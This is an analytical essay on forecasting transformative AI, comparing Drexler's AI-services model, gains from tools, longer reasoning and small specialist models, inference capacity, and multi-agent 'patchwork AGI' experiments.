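Cotra's central figure for a transformative model was 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, but if a petaFLOP machine can match ten brains, the figure is 10^14. In her formula, a model a hundred times smaller also needs about 40 times fewer data points, so the training requirement falls roughly 4,000-fold. That could bring her forecast for TAI forward by about 6.5 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, or 3.5 years if it grows 10.7-fold. But a single general model would benefit as much as a collection of services would, so the petaFLOP comparison is a reason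 to expect TAI sooner by any route.

### Would one general system do better?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed the proposal with Drexler several times and published his doubts in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Thinking Complete, 2019). His main objection was that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. Writing the essay, for example, required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on broad background knowledge. He couldn't see how to split that work between a service that understands ideas and a service that writes essays.

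Ngo accepted that a capable AI might have parts, but he doubted that people should specify what each part does and how it connects to the others, since networks that learn their own internal organisation had been outperforming those organised by hand. He also pointed out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, it is probably more efficient to build them once, in one system. A service that combined all the others to handle unfamiliar tasks would also need a broad understanding of the world, at which point it begins to resemble the general system that Drexler wanted to avoid.

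Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, raised a similar objection, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes in his review of the debate, *How Lumpy AI Services?*, on Overcoming Bias. Shah thought deep learning had shown that training one system to do a whole job works better than assembling it from designed parts. This had happened in computer vision and language processing and seemed to be happening in robotics.

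Drexler did not object to training one system for a whole job, provided it was a real job, but he doubted that "everything" was one. In the talk, he asked what reward could train a single system in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, and why anyone would think of these as one task. He expected few direct links between such skills, so little would be lost by using separate systems. Shah suspected that the skills seem separate because of the limits of human minds.

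Both critics agreed with Drexler that services would come first, which is the point that matters most for timelines. Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the claim that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. For instance, a system might imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding the law as they do. Shah expected this order because structured approaches "tend to be available sooner and to work with less compute". They disagreed with Drexler about whether general systems would take over later.

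Two years later, Shah said that combinations of parts handle the hardest tasks within reach at any given time, and that single systems replace them as data and computing power grow. On this view, services can do each task earlier than a single system can, and how many years earlier depends on how quickly single systems catch up.

### From tools to agents

Drexler expected people to keep making the important decisions, with AI services offering them options. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such arrangements are unstable. A tool AI gives answers but leaves people to act on them, which slows the process. If a person accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, improving the trading program can at most double the speed of the whole process.

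People may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where human players team up with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later, players mainly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the human on the other team made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as faster. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next should learn more from the same resources. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, because it can always decline to act. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps, and that it looks far enough ahead for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the losses.

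Drexler's scheme already includes much of what Gwern wants. Gwern's examples of useful actions include choosing hyperparameters and designing networks, both research tasks that Drexler expected separate services to take over. Drexler also did not object to agents as such. He expected AI to make fast tactical decisions, such as those in battle, and thought leaders would want to keep making the slower strategic decisions themselves.

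Human checking might not add much delay either, relative to forecasts measured in years. Peter McCluskey, another reviewer whom Hanson quotes, considered a project to cure cancer in which people check each subtask. He guessed that the checks would delay the cure by hours or months compared with using an autonomous agent.

Gwern's arithmetic is a bigger problem for the feedback loop in AI research. If AI instantly does half the work in a research project, the project goes at most twice as fast, and if it does 90%, at most ten times as fast. Piecemeal automation therefore speeds up research only modestly until few human tasks are left.

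### Hanson on lumps

Hanson thought the dispute was about how "lumpy" tasks are. Tasks are lumpy if one system has to do many of them together to do them well. He distinguished this from lumpy innovation, in which progress comes in a few big jumps. He had long argued that such innovation is rare.

Hanson compared AI systems to firms. Economists who study when firms make things themselves and when they buy from others have found limits to the advantages of size, though Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few gigantic companies and many people still find that plausible. Firms tend to do better making what needs close coordination with their core decisions or is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson expected AI to follow a similar pattern, and complained that Drexler's critics treated the history of business and software as irrelevant.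 He also noted that even the best machine-learning systems of the time had a lot of internal structure.

The comparison with firms is useful, but a firm that enters a new line of business has to hire and manage more people, whereas a developer can often put a trained model to a new use at little cost. The forces that keep firms small may therefore be much weaker for AI.

Hanson's view also shows that someone can expect many services without expecting them soon. Bergal (2019), who interviewed Hanson with a colleague, reported that Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away.

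### After large language models

Drexler's report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on the language model GPT-2. When he reassessed it in 2023, he thought his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology had turned out very differently from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems supplying specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

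*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, identifies foundation models as what the report was missing. Developers train these models once on broad data and then adapt them to many uses, whereas the report gave readers the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy.

Language models also provide an answer to Drexler's question about the reward. Predicting the next word in a huge, varied collection of text is a single objective, and a model that does it well learns both organic chemistry and ancient Greek, though not physical skills such as tennis. Drexler acknowledged that this significantly weakened his argument that a general system would be more complex to build than a set of services, though he did not consider the point decisive. He also thought that general agents might be easier to develop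 than he had supposed.

A simple calculation shows how a general model can be the cheaper option. Let F be the cost of training it, a the cost of adapting it to one task, and s the cost of training a specialist from scratch. For N tasks, the general model costs F + Na and the specialists cost Ns, so the general model is cheaper when

N > F / (s − a)

Suppose that training a specialist model costs a thousandth as much as training a general one, and that adapting the general model to a task costs a hundred-thousandth as much. The general model is then cheaper if more than about 1,010 tasks must be covered. These figures are only illustrative, but there is a threshold whenever adapting the general model to a task costs less than training a new specialist. Separate services therefore save the most if a few of them are enough to transform the world, and they lose their advantage as their range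 approaches the comprehensive one Drexler wanted.

Other parts of the proposal have lasted better. Developers still train a model, release a fixed version, and specialise it with further training or instructions. They also use AI to develop AI, as Drexler predicted. His examples in 2023 included language models that write training data for other language models and models that give feedback in place of human raters. He said that strongly recursive improvement had not yet occurred, and researchers have since begun to measure how much of AI development is automated. Later work on "patchwork AGI" also includes the idea that a collection can be general even if its members are not, with agents as the members.

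Drexler's view that general agents would offer "no compelling value" has held up less well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. Gwern had predicted this on economic grounds.

Drexler could correctly reply that an agent that fixes a bug or books a flight and then stops is still providing a service by his definition, but this makes the definition very broad. Ngo had warned that "service" was a fuzzy notion that might stop making sense for much more powerful AI. If a general model counts as a service whenever someone gives it a bounded task, Cotra's transformative model could be a service too, and CAIS no longer describes a cheaper alternative to it.

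### Why there is no date

Drexler never attached a dated forecast to the proposal. He wrote that his model of automated research needs no assumptions about how fast research is automated or which tasks are automated first. But he warned that AI might advance surprisingly quickly, and added in an afterword that progress had kept exceeding his expectations while he was writing.

Drexler did not estimate how many services it would take to transform the world or how much computation each would take to develop, and a forecast would need at least those two numbers. Suppose that each service needs a model a hundredth the size of Cotra's, with the same training horizon. By her formula, each would take about 4,000 times less computation to train. If 100 services were enough, the total computation would fall 40-fold, which would bring the date forward by 2.9 years at the slower growth rate and 1.6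 years at the faster one. If it took 4,000 services, there would be no saving unless they could share much of their training, and developers who share most of the training between services are close to building one general model.

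## Getting more from existing models with tools, longer reasoning and small specialists

Developers who already have a general model can get more out of it without a larger training run. They can connect it to tools such as a web browser, let it spend longer on each question, and hand routine work to much smaller models. All three methods cost far less up front than training a new frontier model, so they may offer a cheaper route to TAI. But most of the gains have been measured on only a few kinds of task, and the cost of running the model offsets part of what developers save on training.

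### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to say whether five extra points on a maths test are worth more than three on a coding test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, got around this by converting every improvement into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p on some test, and the same model scores p* once it has a web browser. If a model without a browser would need training compute C′ to score p*, then the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of the browser is

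CEG = C′ / C

A CEG of 5 means that, on this test, the browser is worth as much as five times the training compute.

Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running experiments, for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. Each case gives a lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers trained a little further to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the CEG is above 20.

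| Enhancement | CEG | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (five tools) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Same |
| Looking up similar text in a database | Over 43 on one set of texts, almost nothing on two others | Under 3.3% | Up to 1.1 times |
| Chain of thought (asking the model to reason step by step) | About 9 on several tests | None | 10 times |
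| LATS (an agent that explores many lines of attack) | Over 10 on programming problems | None | About 80 times |
| Verifier (a second model that picks the best of 100 solutions) | Over 26 on maths word problems | 0.05% | 200 times |

A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working through a task. One scaffold, LATS, has the model propose several next steps, try them, reflect on what went wrong, and return to the branch that looks most promising. With LATS, GPT-3.5 beat an unaided GPT-4 on a set of programming problems, although GPT-4 probably took ten times as much compute to train.

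CEG cannot be calculated for many scaffolds. A bare language model cannot operate laboratory equipment however much compute goes into training it, so there is no C′ to put in the formula. Some of the largest values are also suspect, because when extra training compute barely helps on a test, anything that does help gets an enormous CEG. One combination of cleaner training data and majority voting had a CEG of 1,200,000 on a maths test, which Davidson and colleagues considered implausible.

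Their figures are for models from 2023 and earlier, and the gains may be smaller now. When they repeated the chain-of-thought estimate with newer models, they got much lower numbers. The largest model in the original comparison was trained on too little data for its size, which made extra training compute look less useful than it is.

Scaffolds still helped strong models in 2025, though. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from two or three pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In scores compiled in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), Grok-4 solved 67% of the first version and 16% of the harder second version. A bespoke system built on the same model solved 80% and 29%. Those gains can't be converted into a CEG without a scaling curve for these puzzles.

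### What a gain of 20 is worth

If effective compute grows g-fold a year, a k-fold compute saving brings TAI forward by log(k) / log(g) years. By this rule, Toolformer's CEG of 20 would bring TAI forward by 2.3 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, or 1.3 years if it grows 10.7-fold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that physical training compute alone has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate TAI would come 1.9 years sooner.

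There are several reasons to discount this estimate. The rule depends on the saving at the scale of TAI, but Davidson and colleagues measured the gain at the scale of each original experiment. They note that the gain can grow or shrink as models get larger. Chain of thought helped large models more than small ones, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools.

The gain also applies only to some tasks. Toolformer could call a translation system but showed no significant improvement at translation. If TAI requires ten abilities and tools provide a 20-fold gain on nine of them, the tenth still needs the original amount of training compute, and TAI arrives no sooner unless people or some other system can do that part. Tools that help with planning or correcting errors are more useful than a calculator because nearly every long task needs those skills.

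If the gains multiplied fully, a CEG of 20 from tools, 9 from chain of thought and 26 from a verifier would combine to 4,680, equivalent to 6.6 years at the slower growth rate and 3.6 at the faster. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns from combining techniques, but their limited data is mixed. The developers of AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, added six techniques one at a time to a model with a billion parameters. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six additions slightly lowered the score. Majority voting on top of better training data raised the estimated gain from 67 to 2,400 on university-level science problems, but only from 5 to 6 on school maths.

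A forecast may already include part of the gain, as with Cotra's methods for shortening horizons. A forecast made in 2026 starts from models that already come with tools, so it probably includes most of Toolformer's share. Its growth rate may also reflect the steady discovery of new enhancements. Davidson and colleagues listed the speed at which enhancements improve as a question for future research, and without that number nobody can say how much of the 1.3 to 2.3 years the forecast leaves out.

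### Reasoning for longer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each. Writing out its reasoning first lets it do more computation before answering and use earlier steps in later ones. It can also attempt a problem many times and submit the best attempt. Both methods save on training but make every answer more expensive.

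The verifier in the table is an example of trading less training compute for more compute per answer. A model with 6 billion parameters that wrote 100 solutions and submitted the one its verifier rated highest did better than a model with 175 billion parameters that answered once. The small model took about 3 × 10^23 fewer FLOP to train, but writing and checking 100 solutions took about seven times as much compute as one answer from the large model. At 200 tokens per solution, the extra compute cancels out the training savings after roughly 700 million answers.

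That would be plenty for a research project but very little for a consumer product. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Google's services produce about 130 million tokens a second, enough for 700 million such answers in 18 minutes.

Generating more attempts also has diminishing returns. In tests of AlphaCode, a model with 300 million parameters could beat one with 9 billion when the smaller model generated a million candidate programs per problem and the larger one generated a thousand. The larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train, so a thousandfold increase in attempts helped at least as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute. This also depended on testing the programs automatically. A million candidate business plans would be much less useful, because somebody would have to work out which one was good.

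OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index of general capability has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. Over two years the difference is 16 points, which the other models would have needed another 2.7 years to gain.

This estimate is more recent than the CEG figures and covers many more tasks, but it overstates the effect of longer reasoning by itself. Reasoning models also benefited from new training methods that reward correct answers to checkable problems, and developers have put their best efforts into these models. Current models already have the extra points, so the 2.7 years doesn't shorten timelines any further from today.

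### Small models in agents

Agents call language models many times, mostly for routine tasks such as picking a tool, filling in a form in a fixed format or summarising an error message. The position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that small models should do this work. It defines a small model as one that runs fast enough for a single user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

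Running a model with 7 billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion. Training it further for a particular job takes a few hours on a graphics chip, so a developer can add or correct a skill overnight. An agent can collect the training examples itself by recording its requests to a large model and the responses. Some small models also match much larger ones. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, equalled models of 30 billion on tests of common sense and programming while running about 15 times faster. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B, with 8 billion, beat GPT-4o at calling tools.

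The standard objection is that a large model understands language better than a small one of the same generation, and that this advantage extends even to specialised tasks. For work that needs general reasoning, the paper proposes keeping a large model in the system and calling it sparingly. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) similarly recommends large models as a fallback for complex reasoning, safety-critical judgment and very long documents.

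Falling back on a large model for some calls limits the saving. If all calls originally cost the same and small models handle 80% of them at a twentieth of the price, the total bill falls to 24% of what it was. Even if the small models were free, it would still be 20%. The calls left to the large model are also the most likely to matter for TAI, such as deciding which experiment to run.

Small models also often depend on large ones for training. Several of the paper's examples learned from a larger model's answers, and Davidson and colleagues point out that this method cannot improve the largest models, because it needs a better model to learn from. So small specialists mostly make existing abilities cheaper to use. That could make AI spread through the economy considerably faster, but it does little to bring forward the first system that could transform the economy.

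### A network with seven million parameters

Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model is a more radical case, because it learned without a large teacher. It has only two layers and, in its ARC-AGI version, at most 7 million parameters. The network starts with a guess at the answer and a block of working memory. It updates the memory six times, each time using the puzzle, the guess and the previous memory, and then revises the guess. It runs this cycle three times, and can repeat the set of three up to 16 times.

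This network solved 45% of the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles and 8% of the second. DeepSeek R1, a language model with nearly 100,000 times as many parameters, solved 16% and 1%. Training the small network took about three days on four H100 chips. At the chips' full rated speed, that is at most about 10^21 FLOP, well under a hundredth of GPT-3's training compute.

A CEG calculated from these scores would be huge, but it would mostly measure the benefit of practising for the test. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the network on ARC-type puzzles, with a thousand altered versions of each, whereas R1 is a general model. An ordinary 27-million-parameter network given the same kind of training, but without repeated revision, also beat R1 on the first set, scoring 21%. Repeated revision accounts for much of the rest of the lead over R1. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) traces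 repeated revision to a slightly earlier model, also with 27 million parameters, which scored 40%.

Success on one kind of puzzle doesn't carry over to another. After training on a thousand examples, the best version for very hard Sudoku puzzles solved 87% of them, while the language models in the comparison solved none. The same design solved no mazes when it was trained on them. A different version solved 85% of the mazes but only 75% of the Sudokus. Each network gives a single fixed answer to a question, so it can't produce several hypotheses or write an essay. Jolicoeur-Martineau had no theory of why repeated revision works so well, but suspected that it helps to avoid overfitting when data is scarce. If so, the advantage may fade on tasks with plenty of data.

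Grok-4 still did better on both sets of puzzles. A general model with a scaffold can also call a conventional Sudoku program, which needs even less compute than a tiny network. For a small specialist to affect when TAI arrives, its one task has to be extremely valuable and hard for general models to do without it.

### Is there enough computing power to run them?

Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026) that the world's capacity to run agents had grown much faster than its raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. To produce each token, a chip must read the model's parameters and a stored record of the conversation so far, and moving this data often takes longer than the arithmetic. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), Li therefore accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as the usual operations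 per second.

Agents need a lot of memory because they carry long records of what they have read and done. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that all the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second from a large open model if each request contained 8,000 tokens. With 128,000 tokens per request, they could produce only 500 million. Demand was somewhere between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second and growing about tenfold a year, though these numbers rest on rough proxies such as Google's traffic and the habits of engineers at Meta and Apple. If capacity keeps growing 4.6-fold a year and demand tenfold, the ratio of demand to capacity will rise about 2.2-fold a year.

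LATS had a CEG of 10, worth between 1.0 and 1.8 years, but it made each answer about 80 times as expensive. Capacity that grows 4.6-fold a year takes 2.9 years to grow 80-fold. For work that already uses all the available chips, waiting for enough chips to run LATS would therefore take longer than waiting for a model that didn't need it.

Expensive agents would limit research less than office work, because research needs far fewer of them. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable current models, or billions on cheaper ones. If 100 million agents each needed 80 times as much computing power, the same hardware could still run 1.25 million, which is far too few to replace the world's office workers but would be an enormous research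 staff. AI companies also seem willing to give their own researchers priority. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has been growing far faster than any estimate of total capacity.

So running costs already limit the use of expensive methods across the economy, but probably don't yet limit their use in the most valuable research. The limit also loosens as models become more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a method that costs 80 times too much today would become affordable in eight months to two years. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per token as the open model Kimi K2.6 and scored 8 points higher on Epoch AI's index, a gap of about seven months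 at the recent pace of progress.

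## Teams of AI agents with different skills

Running many agents at once is more useful if they can do things together that none of them can do alone. The patchwork AGI hypothesis is that general ability will first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills, none of which is general by itself. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind present it in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) as a reason to monitor networks as well as individual models, and they cite Drexler's work on AI services as a forerunner. If they are right, general ability could arrive earlier than predicted by forecasts of when a single model will be broadly capable.

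### General ability in a network

In a patchwork of AI agents, one agent can pass a task to the agent with the most skill or the right tools. If no single agent is good enough, several can split the task into smaller pieces or work on it together.

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report that none of four AI agents could produce alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse trends in those figures, and Agent A combines the results into a summary.

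But that is mostly because each agent lacks the others' tools, and a developer can connect search, a document reader and a code interpreter to a single model. The example shows a division of labour, but it gives little reason to expect a network to become general before a single model does. A stronger argument would need agents whose abilities differ. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that scaffolds could produce such differences even among agents built on similar models, because a scaffold designed for one field adds knowledge of that field and often makes the agent worse at other things.

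Tomašev and colleagues argue that the strongest model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough. This gives developers a reason to sell many specialist models and to build better routers, the software that chooses among them. AGI would be a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents, with people mainly directing and checking the work. People might also do physical or highly specialised tasks for the network. The paper counts this as a weaker form of patchwork AGI, as long as the agents set the goals. This weaker form could be enough for TAI, unless the human tasks hold back everything else.

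Agents from different developers also need a standard way to communicate. Two existing protocols are the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents exchange tasks. The network of agents will stay sparse if connecting them remains expensive, but it could grow very quickly if standards make connection nearly free. A better orchestrator could then suddenly make the agents already in the network much more capable. A forecaster who tracks only training runs would miss these changes.

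Patchwork AGI would be difficult to recognise because it may not arrive at a clear moment. Tomašev and colleagues propose checking whether a network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of cognitive work. Observers could also track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete, and look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. For timelines, the fairest comparison is between a team and a single agent with the same tools and computing budget, because otherwise the effect of the team's extra resources would be counted as a benefit of teamwork.

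### Competence and coordination

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models firms that can employ people, AI agents or both. It separates competence, which is how good a firm's members are at their tasks, from coordination, which determines how well productivity holds up as the firm grows.

In their worked example, every worker has a coding skill and a writing skill, and a firm needs both. Its competence L is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills:

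L = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

The harmonic mean of two numbers is never more than twice the smaller one, so one weak skill limits the firm's score. Alone, a coder with skills (9, 1) scores 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and a writer with skills (1, 9) scores the same. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in both skills, so it scores 5, even though no one's skills have improved. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence".

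For a firm with m workers and average coordination c, the formula simplifies to:

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

The exponential term is the benefit of dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last term combines two effects of having colleagues: workers can build on each other's results, but they must also spread their attention more thinly. If c is below 1, this term shrinks as the firm grows, and output per worker peaks at

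best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

| Coordination | Best size | Output per worker at that size, with an equal mix of coders and writers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 9.3 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 13.8 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 27.1 |

The coders and writers in the example have a coordination level of 0.75, so the best size for their firm is six members. Merging two such firms into one would lower their total output from 165.3 to 158.9. Greater competence raises output at every size but doesn't change the best size.

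The example also includes coordinators, who score only 1 at both coding and writing but 0.97 at coordination. They would be the least productive workers on their own, but adding one to a firm of six specialists raises its output from 82.7 to 91.0. A test of individual ability would not measure this contribution.

Once coordination passes 1, firms have no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. In a large enough market, the cost of each unit falls towards zero and one giant AI firm takes over, but in a small market demand runs out before this happens. An economy close to the coordination threshold could therefore change abruptly after a small improvement.

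Imas and colleagues give reasons why AI might pass the threshold even though human organisations struggle as they grow. People have limited attention, lose information when they hand over work, and have their own careers to consider. Copies of a model can pass on their entire working state and pursue the same objective.

Copies of a model all have the same skills, so a hundred copies with skills (3, 3) still average (3, 3). Such a model beats any lone specialist in the example but is less competent than the mixed firm. Specialised AI models could gain from being combined, as the firm's specialists do, which favours the patchwork hypothesis. But a general model with skills (6, 6) would beat a mix of specialists that each reach 9 at one task. To compete, specialists therefore have to be much better at their tasks than the best general model, or much cheaper.

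Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. They judge that current AI teams are still below the threshold, based partly on three studies of how well agents work together.

### When more agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, both as single agents and in four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers together. In the other three, they debated as equals, reported to an orchestrator, or did some of both. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total computing budget, so each member of a team had less computing to use than a single agent did.

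| Task | Single agent's average success rate | Relative change with a team, from worst to best design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Technical work at a command line | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

Across all the tasks and designs, the average change was −0.3%.

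The financial result resembles the example from Tomašev and colleagues. One agent studied news and regulation, another read company filings, a third assessed operations, and an orchestrator combined their findings. But the agents had the same tools and usually the same model. The team did better because it could investigate several questions separately, not because its members had different skills.

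In Minecraft, each step depends on the previous one. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, a second checked an inventory that all the agents could already see, and a third did the crafting. The extra messages used computing budget the agents needed for the task.

Teams generally stopped helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The exact threshold is uncertain, partly because two of the six task sets had only 20 problems per configuration. If the pattern holds, teams help with any given task only temporarily, because a single agent using a better model will eventually pass the threshold.

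Teams with an orchestrator also had about a third as many successes per token as single agents, so using specialists would save money only if they cost less than a third as much per token. Small models at a tenth to a thirtieth of the price could be cheap enough if they did the work equally well.

Imas and colleagues also cite Kim's finding that uncoordinated agents amplify errors up to 17.2 times. This figure is an estimate, from the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures create. The error rate on finished tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. Trials averaged 4,800 tokens, so the study provides little evidence about agents that work for hours.

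### Failure rates and returns

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) tested six software frameworks for teams of agents, using GPT-4o and Claude 3 models, and found failure rates of 41% to 86.7%. They tested the frameworks on different benchmarks, so the rates aren't directly comparable. A high failure rate also doesn't show that a single agent would have done better.

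Misalignment between agents accounted for only 36.9% of the failures. The others involved poor specifications or inadequate checking of results, which can also undermine a single agent. Cemri and colleagues thought simple changes would not be enough to fix these problems. A later version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* expanded the data to over 1,000 annotated records from seven frameworks and noted that teams often bring minimal gains on popular benchmarks.

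According to Imas and colleagues, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *Swarm scaling* (September 2026) that output grows in proportion to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Ten times as many agents would then produce about 3.0 to 4.8 times as much. Adding agents brought roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer.

In the worked example about coders and writers, coordination plays the same role as Ord's exponent once a firm is large. At coordination levels of 0.48 to 0.68, the best team would have two to five members. These sizes shouldn't be taken too literally, because they depend on the number 1.75, which Imas and colleagues chose for illustration. Ord's estimate also leaves out the benefit of finishing sooner, which is one of the main reasons to use many agents.

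### Long tasks with automatic scoring

Teams have done better in newer experiments. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, including speeding up code for graphics chips, writing formal proofs and exploiting a flaw in a web browser. The agents were copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, and a program scored every attempt. Wang and colleagues compared 100 agents working alone with ten teams of ten, counting only the best result from each arrangement. On four tasks, they also tried a single team of 100. Team members shared a forum but had no manager or assigned roles.

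The ten small teams beat the 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. They also beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks. The largest gain was in formalising a difficult mathematical theorem, where the best lone agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8.

A simple statistical model helps explain this. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is approximately

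μ + σ√(2 ln N)

A hundred agents working alone get 100 chances at a lucky result, but their average score is low. A single team of 100 gets only one chance. Ten teams of ten have a higher average than lone agents and still get ten chances. On one machine-learning task, lone agents scored 52.1 on average and teams of ten scored 79.0. The teams lost about 17 points by making fewer, less varied attempts, but their 27-point lead in average score more than made up for this.

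On the same task, working for 12 hours instead of six raised a lone agent's average score by only 0.7 points. A pair of agents that worked for six hours each scored 5.4 points higher than a lone agent. Ord found the opposite, that longer reasoning brings the larger gain. The lone agent may have run out of promising ideas after six hours. Extra time would then help little, but another agent might try something else.

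At equal running cost, small-model teams also beat five agents running GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, on four of eight tasks. This is the clearest evidence that a team can substitute for a better model, although it covers only tasks with automatic scoring.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams helped less on tasks that were easy for it. This fits the threshold that Kim and colleagues found. Appointing a manager made the Qwen teams worse, but an orchestrator had worked best in financial analysis, so there doesn't seem to be one best way to organise agents.

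### Copies and genuinely different systems

Wang's teams consisted of copies, so they don't test whether agents with different skills can fill each other's gaps. Copies vary by chance in what they try, which makes repeated attempts useful, but they have the same underlying weaknesses.

Suppose three agents each answer 70% of questions correctly and decide by majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, the vote is right 78.4% of the time. If they all fail on the same questions, it is right only 70% of the time, however many agents vote.

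Something similar happens in mathematical research. *Danus* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating many reasoning agents, reports that extra agents helped when they only had to find an existing path to the solution. When a problem needed an idea that the model would not propose in any single call, extra agents just accumulated shallow conclusions. If TAI depends on such ideas, running more copies of an inadequate model may never produce it.

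In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) favor teams of AI agents that think differently from one another. They argue that such teams search more widely, keep pursuing unpopular hypotheses, and let cautious members work alongside speculative ones. For example, researchers long blamed peptic ulcers on excess stomach acid and nearly abandoned the idea of a bacterial cause, but a few dissenters kept working on it and turned out to be right. Singer and Garzino Demo acknowledge that current multi-agent systems are less diverse than the teams they have in mind. Their evidence comes largely from human groups and mathematical models, so it supports research into diverse teams more than it supports any estimate of when transformative AI will arrive.

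The few experiments with mixed AI teams are less encouraging. Kim and colleagues tried 13 combinations on web research. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated as equals scored 2.0 points higher. But these teams combined stronger and weaker general models. A fairer test of the patchwork hypothesis would use specialists that are each the best at something.

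Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, offer a mathematical argument for specialists. Suppose that a single model learns from N examples with D dimensions of variation, whereas a router divides the problem among K specialists that each face at most d dimensions. Leaving out constants, they estimate that

specialists' error / single model's error = K × N^(1/D − 1/d)

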